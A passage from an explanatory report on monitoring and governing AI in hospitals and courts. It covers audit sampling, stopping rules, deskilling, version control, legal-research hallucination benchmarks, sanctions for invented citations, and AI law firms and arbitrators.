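| Patient outcomes | Hours to years | Outcomes have many causes besides the AI |

The fastest signs that a system is getting worse are also the least conclusive. *Validation is not enough* notes that hospitals typically wait days or weeks to learn which patients really had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the meantime, they can track missing data, the number of alerts and how quickly staff respond. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to audit more cases straight away to check whether errors have risen.

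Override rates are easy to misread. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* recommends separating overrides by specialty and seniority, because a senior doctor who overrides most alerts and a junior one who accepts most of them may point to different problems. If the overall rate falls from 8% to 2%, the AI may have improved or staff may have stopped checking its output. Inserting a few known errors into the queue would show whether staff are still checking.

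Once the AI acts alone, its users can no longer monitor it by counting routine overrides. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that hospitals would also lose their usual audits of discrepancies between reports. They suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays the AI reported as normal. They doubt that incident reports would be enough, because staff seldom file them for medical devices.

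Shared reporting can still reveal a pattern that no single hospital would see. Taylor (2026) reports in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* that ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026. Ten similar reports from ten hospitals would be a strong reason to investigate, but they would not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many errors went unreported.

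### How many decisions to check

Suppose a share p of an AI's decisions are seriously wrong. If reviewers check n decisions at random and recognise every error they see, the chance that they find at least one serious error is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Decisions checked | Chance of finding an error if 1% are wrong | Chance if 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |

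Checking 5–10% of decisions, as Utah plans for its last phase, would mean checking 50 to 100 cases a month here. At 50 a month, the hospital would need six months for a 95% chance of finding at least one error if the error rate were 1%. By then the AI would have made about 60 errors. As the rule of three implies, a month in which the checks find no errors is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

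Reviewers also miss errors. If they recognise only 40% of errors, the chance of finding at least one among 50 cases falls from 39% to 18%. Reviewers will probably do better if they judge the case before seeing the AI's decision and have the full health record rather than only the information given to the AI.

### Sampling risky cases more heavily

A hospital can find more errors with the same number of reviews if it knows which decisions are more likely to be wrong. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 monthly decisions are risky, perhaps because the patient takes many drugs or the AI reported low confidence. The error rate is 7% among these and 0.33% among the other 900, which makes 1% overall. The table compares three ways to choose 50 decisions for review.

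| Cases checked | Chance of finding an error | Standard error of the estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 at random | 39% | 1.4 points |
| 17 risky, 33 others | 74% | 1.1 points |
| 40 risky, 10 others | 95% | 1.7 points |

Checking mostly risky cases is the best way to discover problems, but it gives the least precise estimate of how often they occur, because ten ordinary cases are too few to show much about the 900 they represent. The middle option is better than random sampling both for discovering problems and for estimating how often they occur.

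The estimate must also correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose risky cases make up 10% of all decisions, and reviewers find three errors among 40 risky cases and none among ten others. The raw error rate is 3 in 50, or 6%. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of all decisions gives 0.1 × 7.5% + 0.9 × 0%, or 0.75%. A hospital that reported the raw rate would overstate its AI's estimated error rate eightfold.

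Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested a more refined version. They divided cases into groups, sampled more heavily from the cases in each group that looked most error-prone, and then weighted the results to correct for this. On images of handwritten digits, which a program misread about 1% of the time, 100 cases chosen this way gave as precise an estimate as about 900 chosen at random. The gain was much smaller on most of the other datasets. On a breast tumour dataset, favouring error-prone cases without grouping them did slightly worse than random sampling, while the combined method was 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling.

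The method depends on knowing roughly where the errors are. An AI that is confidently wrong will make errors in the cases that look safest, so every case needs some chance of being selected.

### Setting a stopping rule in advance

People who have spent a year introducing a system will be tempted to explain away its errors. A stopping rule guards against this by stating beforehand which result will end or reduce the AI's autonomy, and who must act on it. Dolin and colleagues propose treating the decision as a statistical test of whether performance has fallen by more than an amount chosen for clinical reasons.

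A simple rule would be for a hospital to check 100 of the AI's decisions a month and suspend it if four or more are seriously wrong. If the true error rate is an acceptable 1%, this will happen in about 2% of months, which gives the hospital about a 20% chance of suspending a good system within a year. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals hold only for a sample size fixed beforehand, and describes methods that stay valid however often someone checks the results.

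One such method keeps a running score that compares an acceptable error rate, here 1%, with an unacceptable one, here 5%.

1. The score starts at 1.
2. Each error multiplies it by 5 (5% ÷ 1%).
3. Each correct decision multiplies it by about 0.96 (95% ÷ 99%).
4. The hospital suspends the AI's autonomy if the score reaches 20.

If the true rate is 1% or lower, the score has at most a one in 20 chance of reaching 20, however long monitoring continues. This follows from Ville's inequality. Three errors in the first 47 cases would trigger suspension, and so would four in the first 87. If the true rate is 5%, suspension takes about 90 reviewed cases on average, or roughly a month at 100 cases a month.

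Under this rule, a long good record drives the score so low that a sudden deterioration takes hundreds of cases to show. A CUSUM chart, which factories have long used for quality control, avoids this by never letting the score fall below its starting value. But the hospital then loses the lifetime guarantee and needs a higher threshold to keep false alarms rare. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes several studies that applied CUSUM charts to medical AI.

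No statistical rule should delay action on a catastrophic error. If the AI approves a tenfold overdose, the hospital should stop using it for that drug on the same day. For less urgent problems, *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for warning and stopping, and retesting before anyone switches the system back on. The hospital can also reduce the AI's autonomy by one step instead of switching it off, for example by having staff approve each decision rather than check a sample.

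The rule should state how often someone checks the figures. Kelly's proposed contract has hospitals compare an AI's performance with its original baseline once a year and whenever the model or the patients change. A yearly check alone would be too slow here, since the AI makes 12,000 decisions a year.

Stopping an AI tool is much easier during a pilot than after a hospital has made it an established service and reassigned the people who used to do the work. *The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nebraska Medicine ended a trial of an AI tool for its cancer registry when accuracy levelled off near 80%.

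### Trust after a visible failure

A single failure often lowers people's trust by more than it should. If reviewers have checked 3,000 decisions without finding a serious error, they can rule out serious error rates above about 0.1%. If they then find one in the next case, that limit rises to about 0.16%, which justifies only a small loss of trust.

The cause of an error can justify withdrawing much more autonomy than the error alone would. If the software confused milligrams with micrograms, every prescription that uses those units is suspect, however good the overall record. Staff then have reason to distrust that function while still trusting the rest, which Lee and See called specificity. California's order against Waymo was similarly limited, barring the company's driverless cars from freeways rather than all roads.

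In one of the best-documented failures of medical AI, hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis alert from Epic, a maker of health-record software, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Sánchez describes a later study of 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Individual doctors could not work out either figure from experience because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

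The University of Michigan Hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because it had begun raising spurious alerts when COVID-19 changed the mix of patients, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021). A rise in alerts is one of the early signals, and here the hospital withdrew the model in response, without waiting for outcome data.

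Staff may stop relying on such a system well before anyone withdraws it. *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems* notes that people quickly ignore an alert that fires too often. This protects patients from some false alarms, but a hospital that counts only the alerts sent will think staff are still using the system.

Earlier experiments found that people can also keep distrusting a system after its fault has been fixed, so a hospital that repairs a system should not assume that staff will use it properly from the first day. The hospital could run the new version silently, show staff the results on the kind of case that went wrong, and repeat the two-stage test of reliance. If staff still reject most of the system's correct advice, further improvements to the software will help patients little.

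### Whether doctors can still take over

Withdrawing an AI's autonomy protects patients only if people can do the work instead. Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that some US health systems now design the off switch before they launch a tool. Keeping enough staff to take over is harder. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI, so a screening service that had cut its staff to match would face 79% more readings as soon as it stopped using the AI.

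The doctors may also be out of practice. The main evidence is the colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, in which Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before four Polish centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after. The share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma, a kind of precancerous growth, fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

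Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, gives several reasons for caution. The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. It is also unclear whether patients were chosen at random for examination without AI in the second period, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of patients. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. However, the later group included more men (45%, compared with 38%), and men are more likely to have adenomas, which makes the fall harder to explain away.

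van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accept the finding but dispute what it implies. They argue that doctors who work with AI practise some skills less and others more, which is harmful only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied to their critics that the study was meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

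A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
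|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors' higher rate after AI could be due to chance or to differences between patients, so there is no clear sign that they learned from the AI either.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If the loss is temporary, unaided performance might be worst just after a hospital switches its AI off, when the hospital most depends on it. The Norwegian trial is also too small to rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error runs from about 23%, which would be a fall, to about 31%, which would be a rise.

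In both studies, a doctor still performed every colonoscopy, so neither tested what would happen after an AI had done the whole task for years. A radiologist who never sees the X-rays an AI clears gets much less practice, and Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see mostly abnormal images may become less sure of what a normal one looks like. Trainees might never learn to recognize normal images well.

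Regular work without AI should help doctors keep their skills, though no trial has yet shown how much is enough. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling such periods and measuring doctors' performance separately with and without AI. Having radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays cleared by the AI could both audit the AI and keep the radiologists in practice.

### When a new version arrives

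Evidence that a model is reliable applies only to the version tested, and AI companies replace their models quickly. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A hospital that uses a model for 1,000 decisions a month would need three months to collect the 3,000 cases required to rule out an error rate above 0.1%, even if people reviewed every one, and the model could be out of date before then.

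The first safeguard is to stop the software from changing without notice. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends locking each version a laboratory uses and reassessing its performance whenever someone retrains the model, changes a threshold or alters how data reach it. For a chatbot, a change to the written instructions that shape its answers should also prompt reassessment. A hospital that buys access to a model over the internet should therefore ask for a fixed version and a minimum notice period before the supplier retires that version.

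The record of each decision should also include the version of the system that made it. *From model failure to system harm* notes that software updates and later safety reports are often poorly linked. Without that link, investigators who receive five reports of the same error cannot tell whether an update caused it.

A regression test runs the new version on cases that the old one has already handled. The cases should include ordinary work, rare emergencies and every serious error found so far. Suppose the old version gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong and the new one gets 40 wrong. The new version may have corrected 30 errors and introduced 20. The net improvement of ten could easily be due to chance, and the 20 new errors may be in cases where doctors have learned to trust the system. Evaluators should review each new error before release, since one fatal error could outweigh 30 minor corrections.

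*AEGIS* automates part of this process. In a demonstration with a sepsis model, it tested successive versions on the same 4,067 patients, rejected any with a sensitivity below 65% and marked any below 66% for clinical review. Using the same patients makes versions easy to compare, but developers who keep seeing the results may tune later versions to those patients, even unintentionally. Part of the test set should therefore stay secret or change over time.

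Repeated testing also raises the chance that a bad version will eventually pass by luck. If a test wrongly passes 5% of unacceptable versions and a company submits 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) offers a solution for AI that analyses drug trials. Before each update, a validator simulates trials under scenarios in which the drug fails to meet the required standard, and counts how often the new version wrongly concludes that it does. The update goes ahead only if the upper confidence bound on that error rate stays within a fixed limit in every scenario. The method also limits the chance of releasing any unacceptable version over the system's lifetime.

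That guarantee covers only the scenarios that the validator simulates. Statisticians can generate realistic trial data fairly well, but nobody can simulate every patient who might ask for a prescription. A hospital would still need to run the new version silently beside the old one, then release it to a small share of patients before the rest.

The FDA's predetermined change control plans let a maker agree much of this with the agency in advance. According to Kelly, a plan cannot extend a product beyond its authorised use, so a maker that wants to cover a new group of patients may need a new application. Such plans suit a company that retrains its own image classifier better than one whose product runs on another company's language model, because the second company may not know what the next version of the model will change. Its plan can still specify the tests that any replacement must pass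 and require the company to keep the old version available in case the new one fails.

### Planning around forecasts of AGI

How much of this work hospitals should prepare for depends partly on forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). The group expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. It puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

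Google DeepMind was more restrained about its own work in October 2026. Its report found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International (2026).

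In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even very capable AI will spread slowly through safety-critical fields, because organisations and rules take years to adapt. Medicine partly fits this prediction. Doctors quickly took up chatbots for letters and advice, but very few products are allowed to diagnose or prescribe alone. A shortage of doctors or a permissive state could still speed up adoption, as Utah shows.

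None of these forecasts is evidence that a particular system is reliable at a particular task. They concern the general ability of future models, while a hospital has to decide about the version it has now, with its own patients and records. Even if the forecasts for 2027 are entirely right, the hospital will still have to count errors, because a model that outperforms every specialist can still renew the wrong drug if nobody gives it the latest kidney test.

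The forecasts are more useful for deciding what to build. If the AI Futures Project is right, better versions will arrive faster than hospitals can test them with present methods, and testing could become the main cause of delay. Hospitals would then benefit from a secret set of test cases, trained reviewers and contracts that let them postpone or reverse an update. If adoption is slower, they will need the same things for the systems they already use. Permanent rules are harder to justify under either forecast. A requirement that a doctor approve every decision may be right this year but harmful in three years, so it should have a review date and state what evidence would change it.

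## Reliability, reliance and autonomy in law

Some legal work can be checked against a definite answer, such as whether a cited case exists or whether a contract has a clause on late delivery. Other legal questions can't be checked this way. If two experienced judges disagree about whether a driver was careless, no test can show which of them is right. Researchers therefore know much more about how well AI does narrow legal tasks than about how well it would decide a contested case.

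### What counts as the right answer

| Task | What researchers score against | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Citing a case | The published decision | Whether a better case exists |
| Finding a contract clause | Clauses that lawyers have marked | Whether a court would enforce the clause |
| Answering a research question | A scoring guide written with lawyers | Whether the answer suits an unusual client |
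| Predicting a ruling | What the court decided | Whether the court was right |
| Deciding a contested case | An expert panel, or an answer built into an invented case | Whether a good judge would give that answer |

To check even one citation, a lawyer has to confirm that the case exists, that any quotation is accurate, that the case supports the point and that no later court has overruled it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware brief that a lawyer had revised with AI. After opponents complained of made-up quotations, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Software that checked only whether the cases existed would probably have passed both versions.

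Scoring a model's predictions against real rulings measures how often the model agrees with the court. This agreement rate has the same weakness as in medicine, because a model that learns how a court usually rules will also learn the court's mistakes.

Researchers can find some of a model's errors without knowing the right answer. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) cites a study in which three now-outdated language models decided which side should win a set of invented disputes. When asked the same question repeatedly, some models gave different answers in up to half the disputes. If only one side deserves to win, a model that picks each side half the time is wrong half the time, whichever side that is. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence of accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

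### Tests of legal research tools

Early language models were bad at legal research. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, cite a 2024 study in which models hallucinated, or produced false or invented material, on 58% to 88% of legal queries. Vendors then sold tools that retrieve real legal documents and base their answers on them. A Stanford group led by Varun Magesh found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading versions of these tools, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The group counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support it, so invented cases may account for only a minority of these errors. The tests date from 2024, so they are a poor guide to current products.

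*VLAIR*, an October 2025 report by the testing company Vals AI, compared four AI products with lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. The products were ChatGPT and three legal tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. The lawyers came from a US firm and worked without generative AI. Graders scored whether each answer was correct, supported by valid sources and clear enough to give a client. The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall and the lawyers 69%.

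The four products finished within four points of each other (LawNext, 2025). If each of the 200 questions had been scored simply as right or wrong, the margin of error would have been about six points, so the products' ranking means little. They struggled most with questions that covered several jurisdictions or asked for specific citations, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*.

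The questions may have favoured AI. Mondaq notes that most seemed to be direct questions with a single answer, which a person could answer in less than an hour. A lawyer advising on a novel merger may spend days working out which question to ask. The published results may also make AI look better than it was, because at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). However, AI has improved a great deal since the tests took place in July 2025.

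Vals AI's first report, from February 2025, compared AI tools with lawyers on other kinds of work. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that the AI product Harvey outperformed lawyers at summarising documents and answering questions about them. Lawyers did better at editing contracts and at research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings. AI tools tended to do better than lawyers on easy cases and worse on those that needed complex reasoning.

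### Trials of lawyers working with AI

Most lawyers use AI as an assistant, so the more useful comparison is between people working with and without it. In a randomised trial published in 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues gave upper-level law students tasks such as drafting letters and analysing the complaint that opens a lawsuit. Some used a tool that retrieves legal sources, others used a model that reasons step by step, and the rest had no AI. Posner and Saran report productivity gains from about 30% to over 100%, depending on the task.

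Both tools also improved the quality of the students' work. Students with the reasoning model wrote deeper analysis but included some invented material, whereas those with the retrieval tool included about as much invented material as students without AI. A firm should assess errors separately from productivity, because a brief written in half the time can still cite an invented case that causes the client to lose the motion.

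Earlier studies of law exams found that GPT helped weaker students most. This could make AI especially valuable to junior lawyers, but they may also be the least able to notice its mistakes. A two-stage test like those used with doctors could show whether junior lawyers notice these mistakes, which a comparison of finished work cannot.

### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. The database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States (Vaquill, 2026). It had listed 1,545 in early June (TinyApps, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026), so it grew by about five cases a day over those four months. In May 2025 it was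 growing by about one a day, judging by The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*.

Like incident reports in medicine, these counts do not give an error rate. Part of the growth may come from judges and opponents checking more often.

In Britain, most of this year's errors came from people representing themselves, often in employment tribunals, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). But the same report describes a senior crown prosecutor who cited an invented case to the High Court. The Guardian understands that the case came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. A lawyer can therefore rely on AI without deciding to use it.

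Courts have responded with penalties that vary widely.

- One US judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).
- A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).
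- A Massachusetts federal judge removed a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of his opponents' costs, as Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports.

Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who cite invented cases still win, because they were right on the merits. A favourable ruling is therefore poor evidence that the AI's research was sound.

Professional rules already put responsibility on the lawyer. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that lawyers must understand the limits of the AI they use, and that the amount of verification needed depends on the tool and the task. Some courts have gone further. Florida's rules, as UNC Law Library describes them, now require filings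 to include verification that the authorities cited exist and that the citations are accurate.

### Why lawyers skip the checks

Checking a legal argument properly can take nearly as long as writing it. Suppose a brief with 20 citations takes six hours to write unaided and half an hour with AI. Confirming that the cited cases exist would take 20 minutes, at one minute each, but reading them closely enough to see whether they support the argument would take five hours, at 15 minutes each.

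| What the lawyer checks | Total time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 minutes | 5 hours 30 minutes |
| Whether each case exists | 50 minutes | 5 hours 10 minutes |
| Whether each case supports the argument | 5 hours 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

A lawyer who reads every cited case to check it loses nearly all the time AI saved. If 2% of the citations are real cases that don't support the argument, and these errors are independent, about a third of briefs will contain at least one. But if only one flawed brief in 50 leads to a $10,000 penalty, skipping the reading costs the lawyer an average of about $67 a brief in penalties, while saving about $1,400 of time at $300 an hour. An unscrupulous lawyer who weighs only the money will therefore skip the reading, and even a conscientious one will be tempted to when facing a deadline.

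Higher fines would change this calculation, but so would faster checking. If the AI linked each claim to its supporting passage and cut the reading time to five minutes, a full check would take 100 minutes and still save nearly four hours. Charlotin offers software that automatically looks for invented references. This makes it quicker to check whether a case exists, but the Delaware brief's failure was about what its cases meant, which takes longer to check.

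Lawyers may also check AI's work less as they get used to it. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it more than those who don't. The title suggests that use builds trust, but people who already trust AI are more likely to use it. The association sells its own AI service, so it has an interest in the explanation that use builds trust.

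### Language models and judges on the same cases

Posner and Saran gave language models cases that other researchers had tested on US federal judges. In *Judge AI*, the case was an appeal by a general convicted of helping an army that committed war crimes. The original researchers varied whether an earlier decision, or precedent, supported the conviction. They also made the general either sympathetic (remorseful) or unsympathetic (contemptuous of the court), a difference they considered legally irrelevant. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction when the precedent supported it.

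| Who decided | Sympathetic defendant | Unsympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | 40% | 100% |
| Law students | 91% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 96% |

Only 31 judges took part, about eight for each of the four versions of the case, so their percentages are rough. The researchers also gave GPT-4o an easier document, with summaries of the long judgments that the judges received in full. Still, the model resembled the students, who followed precedent, more than the judges, who were swayed by the defendant's character.

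*Silicon Formalism* used a more ordinary dispute. A woman injured in a car accident was due $750,000 for pain and similar harms under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. The judge had to choose which state's law to apply. In half the versions, the court sat in Wyoming, where a fixed rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. In the rest, it sat in South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experiment's designers took this to mean the state where both parties lived.

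By that scoring, the 61 judges followed the law 52% of the time. GPT-5 followed it in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. But unlike 200 judges, 200 runs of one model can all share the same mistake. GPT-4.1, an older model, always chose the state where both people lived, so it was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming, for an average of 50%. An appeal to another copy of GPT-4.1 would not have corrected the error.

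### Following precedent and judging well

GPT-5's perfect score shows that it applied the law as the researchers defined it, but it is less clear whether it judged better than the humans. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard allows only one answer. Some judges gave plausible reasons for choosing the state where the accident happened, such as the victim's long hospital treatment there. If those answers were legally acceptable, the judges made fewer errors than the 52% figure implies.

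Judges also seemed to dislike the cap on damages. They applied it in 31% of cases, although the law as scored required it in 46%. Perhaps they thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman two-thirds of her compensation. The judges took part in 2017 and 2018. In 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap because it violated the right to a jury trial, so a judge who had followed the law perfectly would have applied a rule that was soon found unconstitutional. Law changes partly because some judges question a rule or find a reason not to apply it to a case. If a single model decided every case and never did this, mistakes in the law would last longer.

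The war-crimes experiment supports the opposite view. The conduct that led to the general's conviction was the same whether or not he later expressed regret. If judges freed the remorseful general but upheld the conviction of the unremorseful one, following precedent would have protected the unremorseful general from their dislike. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so he would have had no stated bias to challenge on appeal. Posner and Saran add that a model trained on published opinions would therefore not learn the judges' real reasons.

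Departing from precedent is good judgement in some cases and bias in others, so a fair test needs both kinds. Researchers could use some cases where experienced lawyers broadly agree that a rule should give way and some where they agree it should not. A model that always followed the rule would score zero on the first group and 100% on the second. A model might also be swayed by clever advocacy, which human judges learn to resist. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of this that gives 20 model configurations identical arguments from AI advocates of differing ability.

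### Risk scores in bail and sentencing

Judges have worked with simpler algorithms for years. Many US courts use a score, based on facts such as age and criminal record, to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or be arrested again. The judge may follow or override it.

The economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail decisions in which judges could override an algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, as measured by misconduct before trial. The rest did better, so banning overrides would also prevent some good ones. Risk scores do not always change judges' decisions much. Megan Stevenson found that a 2011 Kentucky law requiring judges to consider them changed bail decisions at first, but judges gradually returned to their old habits. Early results from a randomised trial in Wisconsin showed that providing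 scores had little overall effect on judges' decisions.

A judge who overrides a risk score at sentencing has not necessarily made an error. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but reoffending did not clearly fall. This was partly because judges were often lenient with young defendants, whose risk of reoffending is high. Measured against the score, this leniency is under-reliance, but many judges believe that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who commits the same crime, and a risk score does not measure blame. A court can fairly criticise a judge for predicting badly, but it needs a different argument to criticise her for also considering blame.

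### An AI law firm in England

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which covers England and Wales, authorised its first purely AI-based firm, Garfield.Law. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims process. It acts only for claimants and charges £2 for a letter, according to New Law Journal's *AI law firm gets regulatory approval* (2025). Clients upload invoices and contracts. The software then drafts letters and claim forms and guides clients through the process up to trial.

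The firm's limits on its AI address the main known danger. The AI does not propose case law, and named solicitors remain accountable for its work, according to The Legal AI Index's *Garfield.Law*. Most debt claims depend on whether someone did the work and whether the customer paid, so the software can do a lot without citing precedent.

Accounts differ on how closely lawyers supervise Garfield. *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* (Robbie, 2026) reports that no lawyer oversaw the preparation of the firm's first winning case, while *SRA-regulated AI law firm wins first court case* (Solicitor News) describes a model that includes human legal oversight. Both could be accurate if solicitors are responsible for the system but do not read every document. That arrangement would be similar to the sampled review in Utah's last planned phase.

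In that first win, in June 2026, a freelancer recovered £7,000 at Wandsworth County Court (Law Society of Ireland's *First litigation win for AI law firm* (2026)). Garfield says clients have started more than 600 claims and that it has recovered or resolved over £500,000 (Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*). These figures show that people use the service, but they don't measure how often its documents contain errors or how many claims fail. They also leave out harm to the people who receive the demands. If someone paid a mistaken demand to avoid court, the firm would record that as a success. A regulator could check for these problems by having solicitors independently review a random sample of claims, including those that settled early.

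### The AI arbitrator

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision, called an award. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. Restricting it to documents avoids the need to judge whether a witness is telling the truth. Both parties must agree to use it. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the AAA trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards.

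American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes how it works.

1. The parties submit their arguments and evidence, and correct the AI's summaries of them.
2. The AI identifies the key issues and analyses them. A human arbitrator reviews the analysis and gives the AI feedback.
3. The AI drafts an award.
4. The arbitrator revises the draft if necessary, then signs and issues it.

Despite its name, the system therefore needs approval before every decision. The parties can correct a mistaken summary but not a bad argument, because they never see the AI's analysis or draft award. The arbitrator sees the draft before issuing a decision and may lean towards it, as doctors did with AI advice. The AAA could measure this tendency with a two-stage test on practice cases.

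The AAA advertises decisions 20–25% faster and costs 35–45% lower, and calls similar figures "early results". But Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued an award by March 2026, so the figures the AAA was already advertising then could not have come from completed cases. The AAA also told Bloomberg Government that cases would take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, or 40–50% less time (*Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, 2026). Neither set of figures measures whether the awards are right.

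### Courts and improper delegation

Courts already use AI for some administrative and judicial tasks, according to The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), but few legal systems openly let it decide a case. China's Supreme People's Court, for example, told judges in 2022 that they could use AI's output for reference but had to make the decisions themselves.

In April 2026 Quebec's Superior Court annulled the award of an arbitrator who had delegated too much to AI. Every legal citation in the award was an AI hallucination. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), the court held that AI may assist an arbitrator but must not drive the decision. Taylor Wessing (2026) adds that an award might stand if AI played only a minor part.

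The court annulled the award because the parties were entitled to an arbitrator's own reasoning, even if the AI had reached a defensible result. Gowling WLG explains that the losing side had also challenged the arbitrator's treatment of a 90-day notice period. The court replied that legal error was not a ground for annulment and that the notice period was valid anyway.

US courts might be less strict, because federal law lets them overturn awards on only a few grounds, such as misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, told Bloomberg he doubts one invented citation would be enough. The first US challenge to an arbitrator's alleged use of ChatGPT, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, ended in December 2025 without a ruling on the issue because the court lacked jurisdiction. California's Senate passed a bill in January 2026 to stop arbitrators delegating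 decisions to generative AI. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, questions whether courts would enforce an award made without a human arbitrator, even if both parties had agreed to it.

### Whether parties are owed a human decision

European law gives people a limited right to a human decision. The General Data Protection Regulation generally lets people refuse decisions with legal effects made solely by a machine, although consent, contracts and specific laws can create exceptions. The introductory text of the EU AI Act states that humans should continue to make the final decisions in court.

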